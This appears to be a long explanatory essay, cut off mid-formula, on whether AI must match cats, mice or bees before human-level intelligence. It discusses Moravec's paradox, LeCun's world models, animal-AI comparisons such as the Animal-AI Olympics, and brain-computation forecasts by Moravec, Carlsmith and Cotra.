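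He expected robots to follow roughly the same path as animal evolution:

| Period | Nearest animal | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | Carry out fixed programs in factories and some homes |
| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learn from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearse a task in a simulation before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | Human | Reason about what the simulation contains |

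His example was a robot making beef Stroganoff. The reptile-like robot bangs its elbow on the cabinet every time. The mammal-like one gradually learns to use its other arm, and the monkey-like one bangs its elbow only in the simulation.

Moravec expected conventional AI research to make reasoning programs "quite superhuman" over the same decades in which robots gained animal-level skills, and he thought engineers would then combine the programs with the robots. His paradox is therefore consistent with machines proving theorems before they can clear a table. Animal-level skill has to come first only if the goal is a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work.

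### LeCun's cat

The best-known advocate of matching animals first is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a February 2023 post quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that before human-level AI "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI". A year later, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared sizes:

Cat: 800 million neurons × 2,000 synapses each = 1.6 trillion synapses

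GPT-4, as reported: 8 models × 220 billion parameters = 1.76 trillion parameters

LeCun asked why the language model wasn't as smart as a cat if it was about the same size as a cat's brain. A cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little. He concluded that AI was "missing something conceptually big".

The linguist Mark Liberman replied on Language Log that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. Nobody knows how much of that complexity matters. If one synapse is equivalent to 100 parameters, GPT-4 was about a hundredth the size of a cat's brain, and its failures could be due to scale. Language models can also do things no cat can, such as summarise the news. Counting synapses and parameters therefore doesn't settle whether language models lack an essential part.

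LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, so he has a financial interest in the argument. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In his slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, but says that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher without training, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He defines intelligence as the ability to do new things with little or no training.

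He argues that text alone can't teach a machine enough about the world, and compares how much data a language model and a small child receive:

Language model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Child aged four: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A token is a word or part of one. The nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish the text, but the child has taken in slightly more data in four years.

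The calculation measures how much raw data vision supplies, but not how much of it is useful. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as what she saw a moment earlier. Children born blind receive hardly any of this data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. But they have touch, hearing and bodies to move, so LeCun could still be right that language isn't enough.

### Planning with a world model

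LeCun wants to give machines a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes an action. A robot with a good world model could try out actions in it and choose the best, much as Moravec's monkey-like robot would.

Many companies have tried to build such models by predicting every detail of future video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains why he thinks this fails. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody can do that for every possible next video frame, and many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable anyway. His solution is to leave out such details, much as the gas law in physics relates pressure to temperature and volume while ignoring the positions of individual molecules.

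His design is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an observation xₜ at time t into a shorter description sₜ. Another, the predictor, takes that description and an action aₜ and predicts the next description:

sₜ = Enc(xₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Engineers train both networks to make the prediction ŝₜ₊₁ close to Enc(xₜ₊₁), the description of what really happened. The encoder could give everything the same description, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Engineers prevent this with extra training rules, such as rewarding descriptions that carry more information.

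To plan, the machine encodes a goal and searches for the actions a₀, a₁, … aₙ₋₁ that minimise

distance(ŝₙ, s_goal) + penalties for unsafe steps

This works best for short tasks. Travelling from a New York office to Paris takes millions of small muscle movements, and nobody plans them all in advance. People first decide to go to the airport, then to find a taxi, then to stand up. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes LeCun as admitting that "nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning" of this kind. If a cat's planning depends on it, LeCun doesn't yet have a design for a machine that matches a cat either. He told the Brown audience that in five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

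### Zador's mouse

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also thinks animals should come first, but he credits evolution with much more of what they can do. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he notes that one network for answering questions about images learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear that many answers. But animals manage with far less time to learn. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches.

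Some complicated behaviour is innate. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig their own species' style of burrow. More often, genes provide a structure that experience fills in. Young rats begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems inborn, but each map depends on where the rat has been.

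Zador describes this as two loops of learning, in which evolution improves the brain's wiring rules over generations and each animal then learns within its lifetime. Training an artificial network from scratch has to do the work of both. This weakens LeCun's comparison of data, which leaves out what evolution contributed before the child was born. His example of the 17-year-old driver leaves this out too, along with 17 years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson.

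Zador thought human intelligence might be "only a small step away" from a mouse's, since he knew of no fundamentally new principle in the human brain. But he also wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since become fluent without first matching a mouse. Perhaps language was the small step, or perhaps the models could skip mouse-level abilities because they learned from text by people who already had them.

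In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and 25 co-authors, including LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test" to measure how close machines are to matching animals. Alan Turing's original test asks whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

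As with the "digital sphinx", realistic behaviour doesn't show that a machine works the way an animal does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that models of intelligence should also match an animal's internal activity as closely as individual animals match each other. This matters for explaining brains, but it isn't needed to judge whether a robot can do a practical task such as loading a dishwasher.

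The embodied test is also too strict to be a requirement for human-level intelligence, because people would fail most versions of it, such as jumping through trees like a squirrel. Zador and colleagues expect the benefit to come from skills that animals share, such as moving around, handling objects and coping with the unexpected. They think engineers who had built one convincing animal might find it easy to adapt the system to other species, including people.

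### Did researchers pick the tasks that fit?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox properly. That would mean taking a broad sample of tasks and comparing how hard each is for people and for machines. He thinks the paradox seems true because researchers mostly discuss two of the four possible kinds of task:

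| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses; judging an image's brightness | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely discuss noughts and crosses because it is too easy, or share prices because they make so little progress. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of the four boxes. If a, b, c and d are the numbers from left to right, top row first, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is

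φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With all 400 tasks, φ is 0, so how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. If we ignore the easy-easy and hard-hard boxes, a and d become 0 and φ becomes −1, and the remaining tasks seem to show that human and machine difficulty are exact opposites. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a similar point, that the two kinds of difficulty aren't closely aligned.

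This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general forecasting rule, but Moravec's examples are real. Robots struggled for decades with things that toddlers do, and that still needs an explanation.

Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Researchers used to cite it as a typical task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Then around 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s and graphics chips that researchers had only recently begun to use. Vision is among the oldest abilities that Moravec discussed, but its age didn't prevent this progress. Narayanan warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly.

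He also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines outside areas with clear rules, such as chess, because most real reasoning depends on common sense. A program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each, but nobody can give it instant, reliable marks for millions of legal arguments. Mathematics is closer to chess, since a computer can check a formal proof, so success there is weaker evidence that machines will do well in law or management than it might seem.

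### Evolution or training data?

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) keeps part of Moravec's explanation but adds training data as a factor. He expects machines to master a task sooner if evolution did little to optimise people for it, and if machines can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

Erdil argues that an old ability isn't necessarily highly optimised, because there must also have been strong selection for improving it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but being unusually good at it is of little use if the rest of the species isn't, so people still exchange information far more slowly than computers do. To judge how heavily evolution has optimised a skill, Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. Nearly everyone can walk and pick things up well, as we would expect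 if evolution had optimised those skills heavily, but the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones. He predicted that machines would take over abstract research, programming and some management tasks before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons.

Progress since 2024 fits that order so far, with machines advancing quickly in programming and mathematics. But training data could explain most of this, regardless of when each ability evolved. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, and a computer can often test whether new code works. No comparable record exists of what plumbers feel and do with their hands. To separate the two explanations, we can look at an old ability for which there is plenty of data, such as object recognition. Machines became good at it once they had large sets of labelled images and enough computing power. That suggests data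 matters more than evolutionary age, at least for perception.

### What robots have managed

If the shortage of data is the main problem, ordinary video might help. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes results from V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system from LeCun's group at Meta. The team trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They then used it to control arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data, and the arms picked up objects and put them down to match a picture of the goal.

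Meta reported that this worked in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts with unfamiliar objects. That is impressive after so little robot training, but the arms worked at a table, doing one simple job at a time. For the longer tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so people did some of the planning that LeCun says nobody knows how to automate. When the system made five guesses about what a person in a kitchen video would do next, the right action was among them only about 40 per cent of the time.

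In his slides, LeCun also credits the earlier V-JEPA with some common sense. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In one set of tests, its predictions were worse for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, much as a baby looks longer at something surprising. But on a harder set that Meta released later that year, most models did little better than guessing, while people were almost always right.

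In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence put a wheeled robot with two arms into homes that weren't in its training data and told it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. Its training data included about 400 hours of similar robots working in roughly 100 other homes. In the company's tests it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home, though it still made mistakes. The tests mostly measured how many steps of a job the robot completed, so it could score well and still leave a room untidy.

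Robots have made more progress in walking. In 2022 a team at ETH Zurich sent a four-legged robot up a hiking trail near the city. It climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the time recommended for human hikers. It had learned to walk in simulation, with far more practice than a foal gets. LeCun objects to machines needing so much practice, but his objection is about sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs, not about whether the robot can learn to climb the hill. Similarly, Narayanan says self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, although they took more than 15 years of testing on public roads and still can't drive everywhere a person can.

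### Does the cat have to come first?

The claim is false as a general rule, because machines have passed expert tests in mathematics without a cat's ability to climb, hunt or find its way around an unfamiliar house. LeCun accepts the results in mathematics and programming, so his claim must be about the whole range of human abilities.

The claim that machines must match a cat first is partly true for physical work. A robot that replaces a plumber has to see, balance and handle unfamiliar objects, which are skills animals have. But it doesn't need every skill a cat has. A robot could be a good plumber without being able to jump onto a wall, and engineers might train it directly on video of plumbers without first making an artificial mouse or cat.

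Common sense is harder to judge. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun argues that developers train language models on common questions, but people can always ask something unusual, and then a system that seemed brilliant may give a stupid answer. If he is right, models will keep failing in new situations however many answers they learn. But he has previously underestimated what models can learn from text. In a 2022 interview with podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions.

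For a machine, answering a question about a table is still easier than carrying the table through a narrow doorway. A lawyer or mathematician may need only the physical knowledge that people can put into words, while a nurse or builder also needs physical knowledge that people can't. If human-level machine intelligence means doing nearly every intellectual task, it might therefore arrive before a machine can match a cat. A machine with human-level intelligence could then help engineers design better robots, including ones that match a cat.

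## How do machines compare with animals on the same tasks?

The argument from scale starts from the claim that machines already match small animals. To check this, researchers have to give an animal and a machine the same task, or one as similar as possible. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used published results to compare how accurate honeybees and an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, were and how much computation each needed.

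The choice of task matters because some comparisons reveal little. People are so inefficient at arithmetic that comparing a brain with a calculator would reveal almost nothing about the computation needed for anything else. Shor wanted a task that required learning something new and was neither a bee's speciality nor completely foreign to it. She chose recognising a category from very few examples, mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and programs on it.

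### Sorting pictures

The bees' results come from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues in Australia. Each bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture on the far wall of the first chamber. She flew through a hole in that wall and looked through a transparent screen at four more pictures, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water.

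At first, the right picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees landed first on the right picture about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Zhang's team then used new pictures, and the right one matched the sample only by category, so a bee that had seen one landscape had to pick a different landscape. The bees were still right about 60 per cent of the time, though nobody had trained them to match categories.

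Shor compared the bees with a neural network that Kwonjoon Lee's team published in 2019. The network sees one labelled example from each of five categories, then sorts a new picture into one of those categories. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time, while guessing would have scored 20 per cent. Its pictures were 32 pixels square. Shor estimates that the bees, which have coarse eyesight and chose from a distance, saw each picture at about 20 pixels square.

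The machine chose among five options and the bees among four, which is easier, so Shor calculates that the bees' 60 per cent is equivalent to about 55 per cent on the machine's version. She picked the weakest program on the list because it was closest to the bees; others scored up to about 90 per cent. The bees' pictures may have been harder, since the two kinds of flower looked much alike.

### Counting the computation

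Brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so Shor asked how much computation it would take to simulate a bee's brain well enough to perform as the bee does. She added the work of passing signals across synapses to the work of deciding when each neuron fires:

computation per second = S × r × c + N × d

S is the number of synapses, r is how often each one carries a signal, c is the FLOP needed for each signal, N is the number of neurons, and d is the FLOP/s needed for each neuron's decisions. With a billion synapses and a million neurons, Shor's central estimates give

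10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 + 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The values of r, c and d come from an estimate for human neurons, and she wasn't sure that they suit a bee's. She then counted only a third of the total, because about a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which she took to do most of the visual processing and learning. She guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

bee: 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

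classifier: about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP

On these figures the bee uses a thousand times as much computation as the classifier.

The estimate of the computation behind the bee's choice is very uncertain. It ranges from about 3 × 10⁸ to 2 × 10¹² FLOP if we put the lowest and highest values that Shor quotes for r, c and d into her formula.

The classifier's figure is probably too low. Shor scaled it from a different network, and wrote that working it out from the network's design would probably be more accurate. Lee's network has four blocks of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters, and the image halves in width and height after each block. Each layer needs

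multiplications = width × height × 9 × channels in × channels out

where the 9 comes from filters that cover three pixels by three. Over the 12 layers this adds up to about 500 million multiplications and as many additions, or 10⁹ FLOP. That is 50 times Shor's figure, and reduces the gap from a thousandfold to about twentyfold. It is also within the range for the bee, so the comparison can't show which of them is more efficient.

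The remaining gap is partly due to an unfair comparison, because the bee also uses its brain to fly, navigate and communicate with other bees, while the classifier only classifies. Even within the mushroom bodies, only some of the activity may be involved in processing the pictures. The estimate that Shor borrowed from assumes that people use between 0.3 and 10 per cent of their visual cortex to classify images. If the same were true of the mushroom bodies, the bee's choice would take between 6 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. Lee's team had also trained their network for this kind of test, whereas the bees had learned only to match identical pictures.

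Bees also learned from far fewer examples than the classifier, which trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures before the test. Shor considers bees much more sample-efficient, though evolution may have given them useful knowledge about flowers and landscapes. A reader pointed out that Shor had counted the computation for running the classifier but not for training it, which takes far more.

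The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave other reasons in the comments under the essay, which the user guicost posted on the forum LessWrong. For example, bees also use their eyes to judge distance and movement, and can probably classify a wider range of images. A machine doing human work would also need broad abilities, so Shah didn't expect it to use a thousand times less computation than a human brain. His "wild" guess was about 20 times less.

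Shor concluded that bees and classifiers were roughly comparable, and that brains are therefore a reasonable guide to how much computation machines need. That is fair for this one task, but it doesn't show that machines match bees in general. Another reader suggested the harder test of seeing how much of a bee's behaviour engineers could reproduce by combining several programs in a drone. The drone that finds its way home with a bee-like learning flight reproduces one part of that behaviour.

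### What makes a comparison fair?

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Instead of calculating, Hans stopped tapping when he saw people shift their posture slightly, which they did without realising it when he reached the right number.

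Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, warn of a similar problem with neural networks, which can score well by using patterns unrelated to the ability being tested. One image classifier labelled a picture of the Alps as a dog after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. The best protection is to vary features that shouldn't affect the answer and check that performance holds up.

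Zhang's team tested simpler explanations for their bees' choices. They kept moving the rewarded picture so the bees couldn't memorise its position. When all the pictures were identical and only one had sugar behind it, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell. They could still match categories when the pictures were grey, so they weren't relying on colour alone. They could also learn to tell two landscapes or two round flowers apart, so they weren't grouping pictures just because they couldn't distinguish them. But they may have used simple cues, such as the horizon in every landscape. The experiment shows that bees can group pictures, but not whether they have any idea of what a landscape is.

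A low score can also mislead, because an animal may have an ability and not show it. The bees were wrong 40 per cent of the time even when the match was exact, so trouble with categories can't explain most of their mistakes. The pictures may have looked too small, or, as Shah suggested, a bee sometimes wanted to do something else. One bee matched a new set of pictures correctly on 38 of 46 visits, far above the average. People make odd mistakes too. Voudouris and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults sometimes steered a reward away from a trap on top of a tube, although they knew that things don't fall upwards.

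Senses and bodies also need to match as closely as possible. If the classifier had worked from sharp photographs while the bees saw a 20-pixel blur, its higher score would have been weak evidence of better learning. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that researchers allow for the limits of the system they are testing, so that they neither exaggerate its abilities nor overlook them. Giving people the same test also helps, because it can show that a task is harder than it looks. Betty the crow bent a wire into a hook without training, but children don't do this reliably until they are about eight to ten.

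### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 researchers in Cambridge and London set up a competition that gave programs the kind of tests psychologists give to animals. The program controls a ball in a simulated square room 40 times as wide as the ball. It gains points by touching green or yellow "food", loses points as time passes, and fails if it touches anything red. The room can also contain walls, tunnels, ramps and blocks to push.

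The organisers built 300 tests from these parts, with three versions of each. They showed developers the room and the objects but kept the tests secret so that nobody could train a program on them. Most of the 60 or so entries had learned by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning.

Voudouris and colleagues later gave 40 of the tests to children aged six to ten as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 of the programs, excluding any child or program that failed two of the four tests on the easiest level. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the possible points and the programs earned 34 per cent. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen program outscored a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half.

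| Level | What the player has to do | Program beats child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find food in an open room | 35% |
| 2 | Choose the better of several rewards | 43% |
| 3 | Get round or over obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoid dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Work out where hidden food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Repeat earlier tasks in different colours | 10% |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8 | Remember food that has rolled out of sight | 5% |
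| 9 | Compare numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The programs came close to the children only on the first two levels. They scored 25 per cent on tool use, which isn't much of an achievement, since most of the children did badly on it too.

The results also suggest that the programs rely on shortcuts. Ironbar, the program with the highest score on these 40 tests, did better than 97 per cent of the children at finding food in an open room. When the researchers changed the colours of the walls and floor, it did better than only 1 per cent of them. The programs as a group also performed very differently on even a simple search for food when the room was oddly coloured, whereas a child who can find food in a white room can also find it in a purple one.

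The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The children had twice as long for each test, because they played through a web browser and the researchers wanted to allow for slower reactions. But the programs had practised in the arena for far longer than the children, who had a two-minute video and some warm-up rounds. Age made no clear difference to the children's scores, and Voudouris and colleagues suspect that video game experience mattered more. If so, the scores partly measure skill with the controls. At least six children passed each test, so none of the tests was impossible.

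Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, updated the arena and tested a newer program, Dreamer-v3, which had set records in *Minecraft*. They trained it on one version of every test, an advantage the 2019 entrants didn't have. It would still have finished 25th out of 64, two places ahead of a program with a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food it detects.

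A standard version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. Yet the top two entries in 2019 were both customised versions of PPO. So how developers adapt and train a program can matter more than the basic method, and one bad result doesn't show that a method can't do the task.

The same team recreated the box in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals to press a lever for food. The program had to press a button, then collect the food that appeared. When started from random places in the room, Dreamer-v3 learned to do this but standard PPO didn't. Dreamer-v3 performed better if it first trained in front of the button and then started from gradually further away. Skinner trained animals in small steps for much the same reason.

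### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model received a picture of what lay ahead, replied with written commands to think, turn by some angle or move some distance, and then received a new picture. The models attempted the same 40 tests as the children, three times each.

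The models passed some tests on the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better at every level, and no model did better than the ten best programs from 2019. Mecattaf and colleagues repeated the first three levels with a worked example added to the instructions, to match the children's introductory video. This made little difference overall, though GPT-4o improved enough on the obstacle tests to match the weaker children.

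The models had never trained in the arena, which makes their few successes more impressive. They had other serious disadvantages. A model that turned around saw nothing during the turn, so it could miss food directly to its right. Models often headed almost straight for the food but slid past it, because they couldn't correct their course mid-move as the children could. Some of their failures were therefore due to poor steering. They could give at most 30 sets of commands per test, and they began each test with no memory of the previous ones. These models are more than two years old, so their scores don't show what a current model would do.

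Other tests remove the steering problem by asking models to judge pictures or videos. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) borrowed ideas from animal psychology to test perception and prediction separately. Nearly all the models scored near chance at telling one path of movement from another, which is much simpler than tracking food behind a wall. If a model can't see how something moved, a wrong prediction about where it will go next doesn't show that the model can't reason about objects.

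*CogGym* (2026), the newest broad comparison, tests models against people. It converted 258 experiments on human common sense, from 100 papers, into a standard format and gave them to 50 language models. It uses R² to measure how closely a model's answers follow people's, with 1 being a perfect match. To estimate how well any model could be expected to do, the researchers also measured how closely the answers of one half of the human participants matched those of the other half.

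| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models matched people better, but they have improved much more slowly here than in mathematics and programming. This fits LeCun's view that common sense lags behind formal reasoning. However, *CogGym* scores models on how closely their answers match people's, including people's mistakes, so a model could lose marks for judging a scene more accurately than most people.

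Animals can take tests in virtual worlds too. In 2022 Matthias Allritz and colleagues reported that chimpanzees could find their way to hidden fruit in one, but the team didn't test any programs there. Voudouris and colleagues hope to let animals play the Animal-AI tests with a joystick or touchscreen, or to build real rooms that match the simulated ones. Without such experiments, researchers can compare a program's score in the arena with an animal's only indirectly, because the animal took a physical version of the test that the program never took.

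## What do forecasts based on brain size predict, and how have they done?

Comparing machines with animals one task at a time is slow, and it's hard to turn the results into a date for human-level machine intelligence. Some forecasters instead estimate how much computing a brain does, then work out when engineers will have as much. A quantity taken from biology for this purpose is called a biological anchor. Hans Moravec used one in forecasts he made over several decades, and enough of the dates he predicted have passed that we can check them.

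### Moravec's retina

Moravec began with the retina because he knew how to program part of what it does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) explains that the retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each of these detections, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

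Retina: 1 million × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Brain: 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second

Moravec put animals on the same scale. He estimated a housefly at 100 million instructions per second, about the same as the computers that steered experimental cars in the 1990s. *Rise of the Robots* gives 5 billion for a lizard, 100 billion for a mouse and 5 trillion for a monkey. His timetable was much the same as in 1991, with lizard-like robots by 2010 and human-like ones by 2040.

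Many AI researchers thought this far too optimistic, since 50 years of work had barely produced machines that matched an insect. Moravec replied that the researchers' computers had hardly become faster for 30 of those years. As funding shrank, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and from 1960 to 1990 most AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second.

But his estimate for the brain kept rising. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) puts his 1970s figure at 1 trillion, based on the brain's switching operations. It rose to 10 trillion in *Mind Children*, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 100 trillion when he scaled by volume instead. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) calls the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation". The retina does a fairly simple job, and its computing needs may be a poor guide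 to those of memory or reasoning.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way to measure that fraction, and later programs needed far less computing. In 2009 a mobile phone running Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. By the same reasoning, Kasparov would have been using about a 300,000th of his brain.

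Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. By 2004 Virginia Tech had passed that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. He later predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach 100 trillion operations per second by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, reached that speed in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, although its operations are less flexible than the instructions Moravec had in mind.

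Household robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He expected that by 2010 machines as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but they did only one job, and in 2025 the best household robots still made mistakes when they tidied an unfamiliar kitchen. One modern graphics card has about 20,000 times the computing power that Moravec estimated for a lizard.

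Moravec had said it would count against his argument if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once their computers matched the whole brain in computing power. Housework may now be such a skill. But robots may lack it because they need more training, rather than because brains have some special property. Moravec imagined that factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would train software before engineers copied it into robots, but he based his dates only on the computer inside the robot.

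### How much computing does a human brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith made a more careful estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

The mechanistic method adds up the work that the brain's parts do, as Eleni Shor later did for bees. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal:

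Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, much as Moravec did. The limit method uses energy. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

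If every FLOP requires at least one erasure, this is also a ceiling on the brain's FLOP/s, though the true figure could be far lower. The communication method starts from how much information parts of the brain can exchange. Carlsmith hadn't checked the existing estimates and mainly hoped others would.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, which went on sale in 2017, can together reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate assumes that someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. The 10¹⁵ figure is a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give for simulating a human-scale brain. A simulation has to reproduce biological details that a machine built only to perform the same tasks could leave out.

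### Cotra's anchors

A machine with as much computing power as a brain still has to learn, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did but might not match every human ability.

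Nobody knows which biological process best corresponds to training a machine, so Cotra used six anchors and gave each a weight. These weights add up to 90 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The table follows a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
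| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A machine has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animals' brains since neurons first evolved | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

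*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives the arithmetic behind the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra thought this was implausibly cheap for something that would transform the world, and raised the estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP. She was right to raise it, because Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training in 2022 and didn't come close to transforming the world.

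The three network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra used

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

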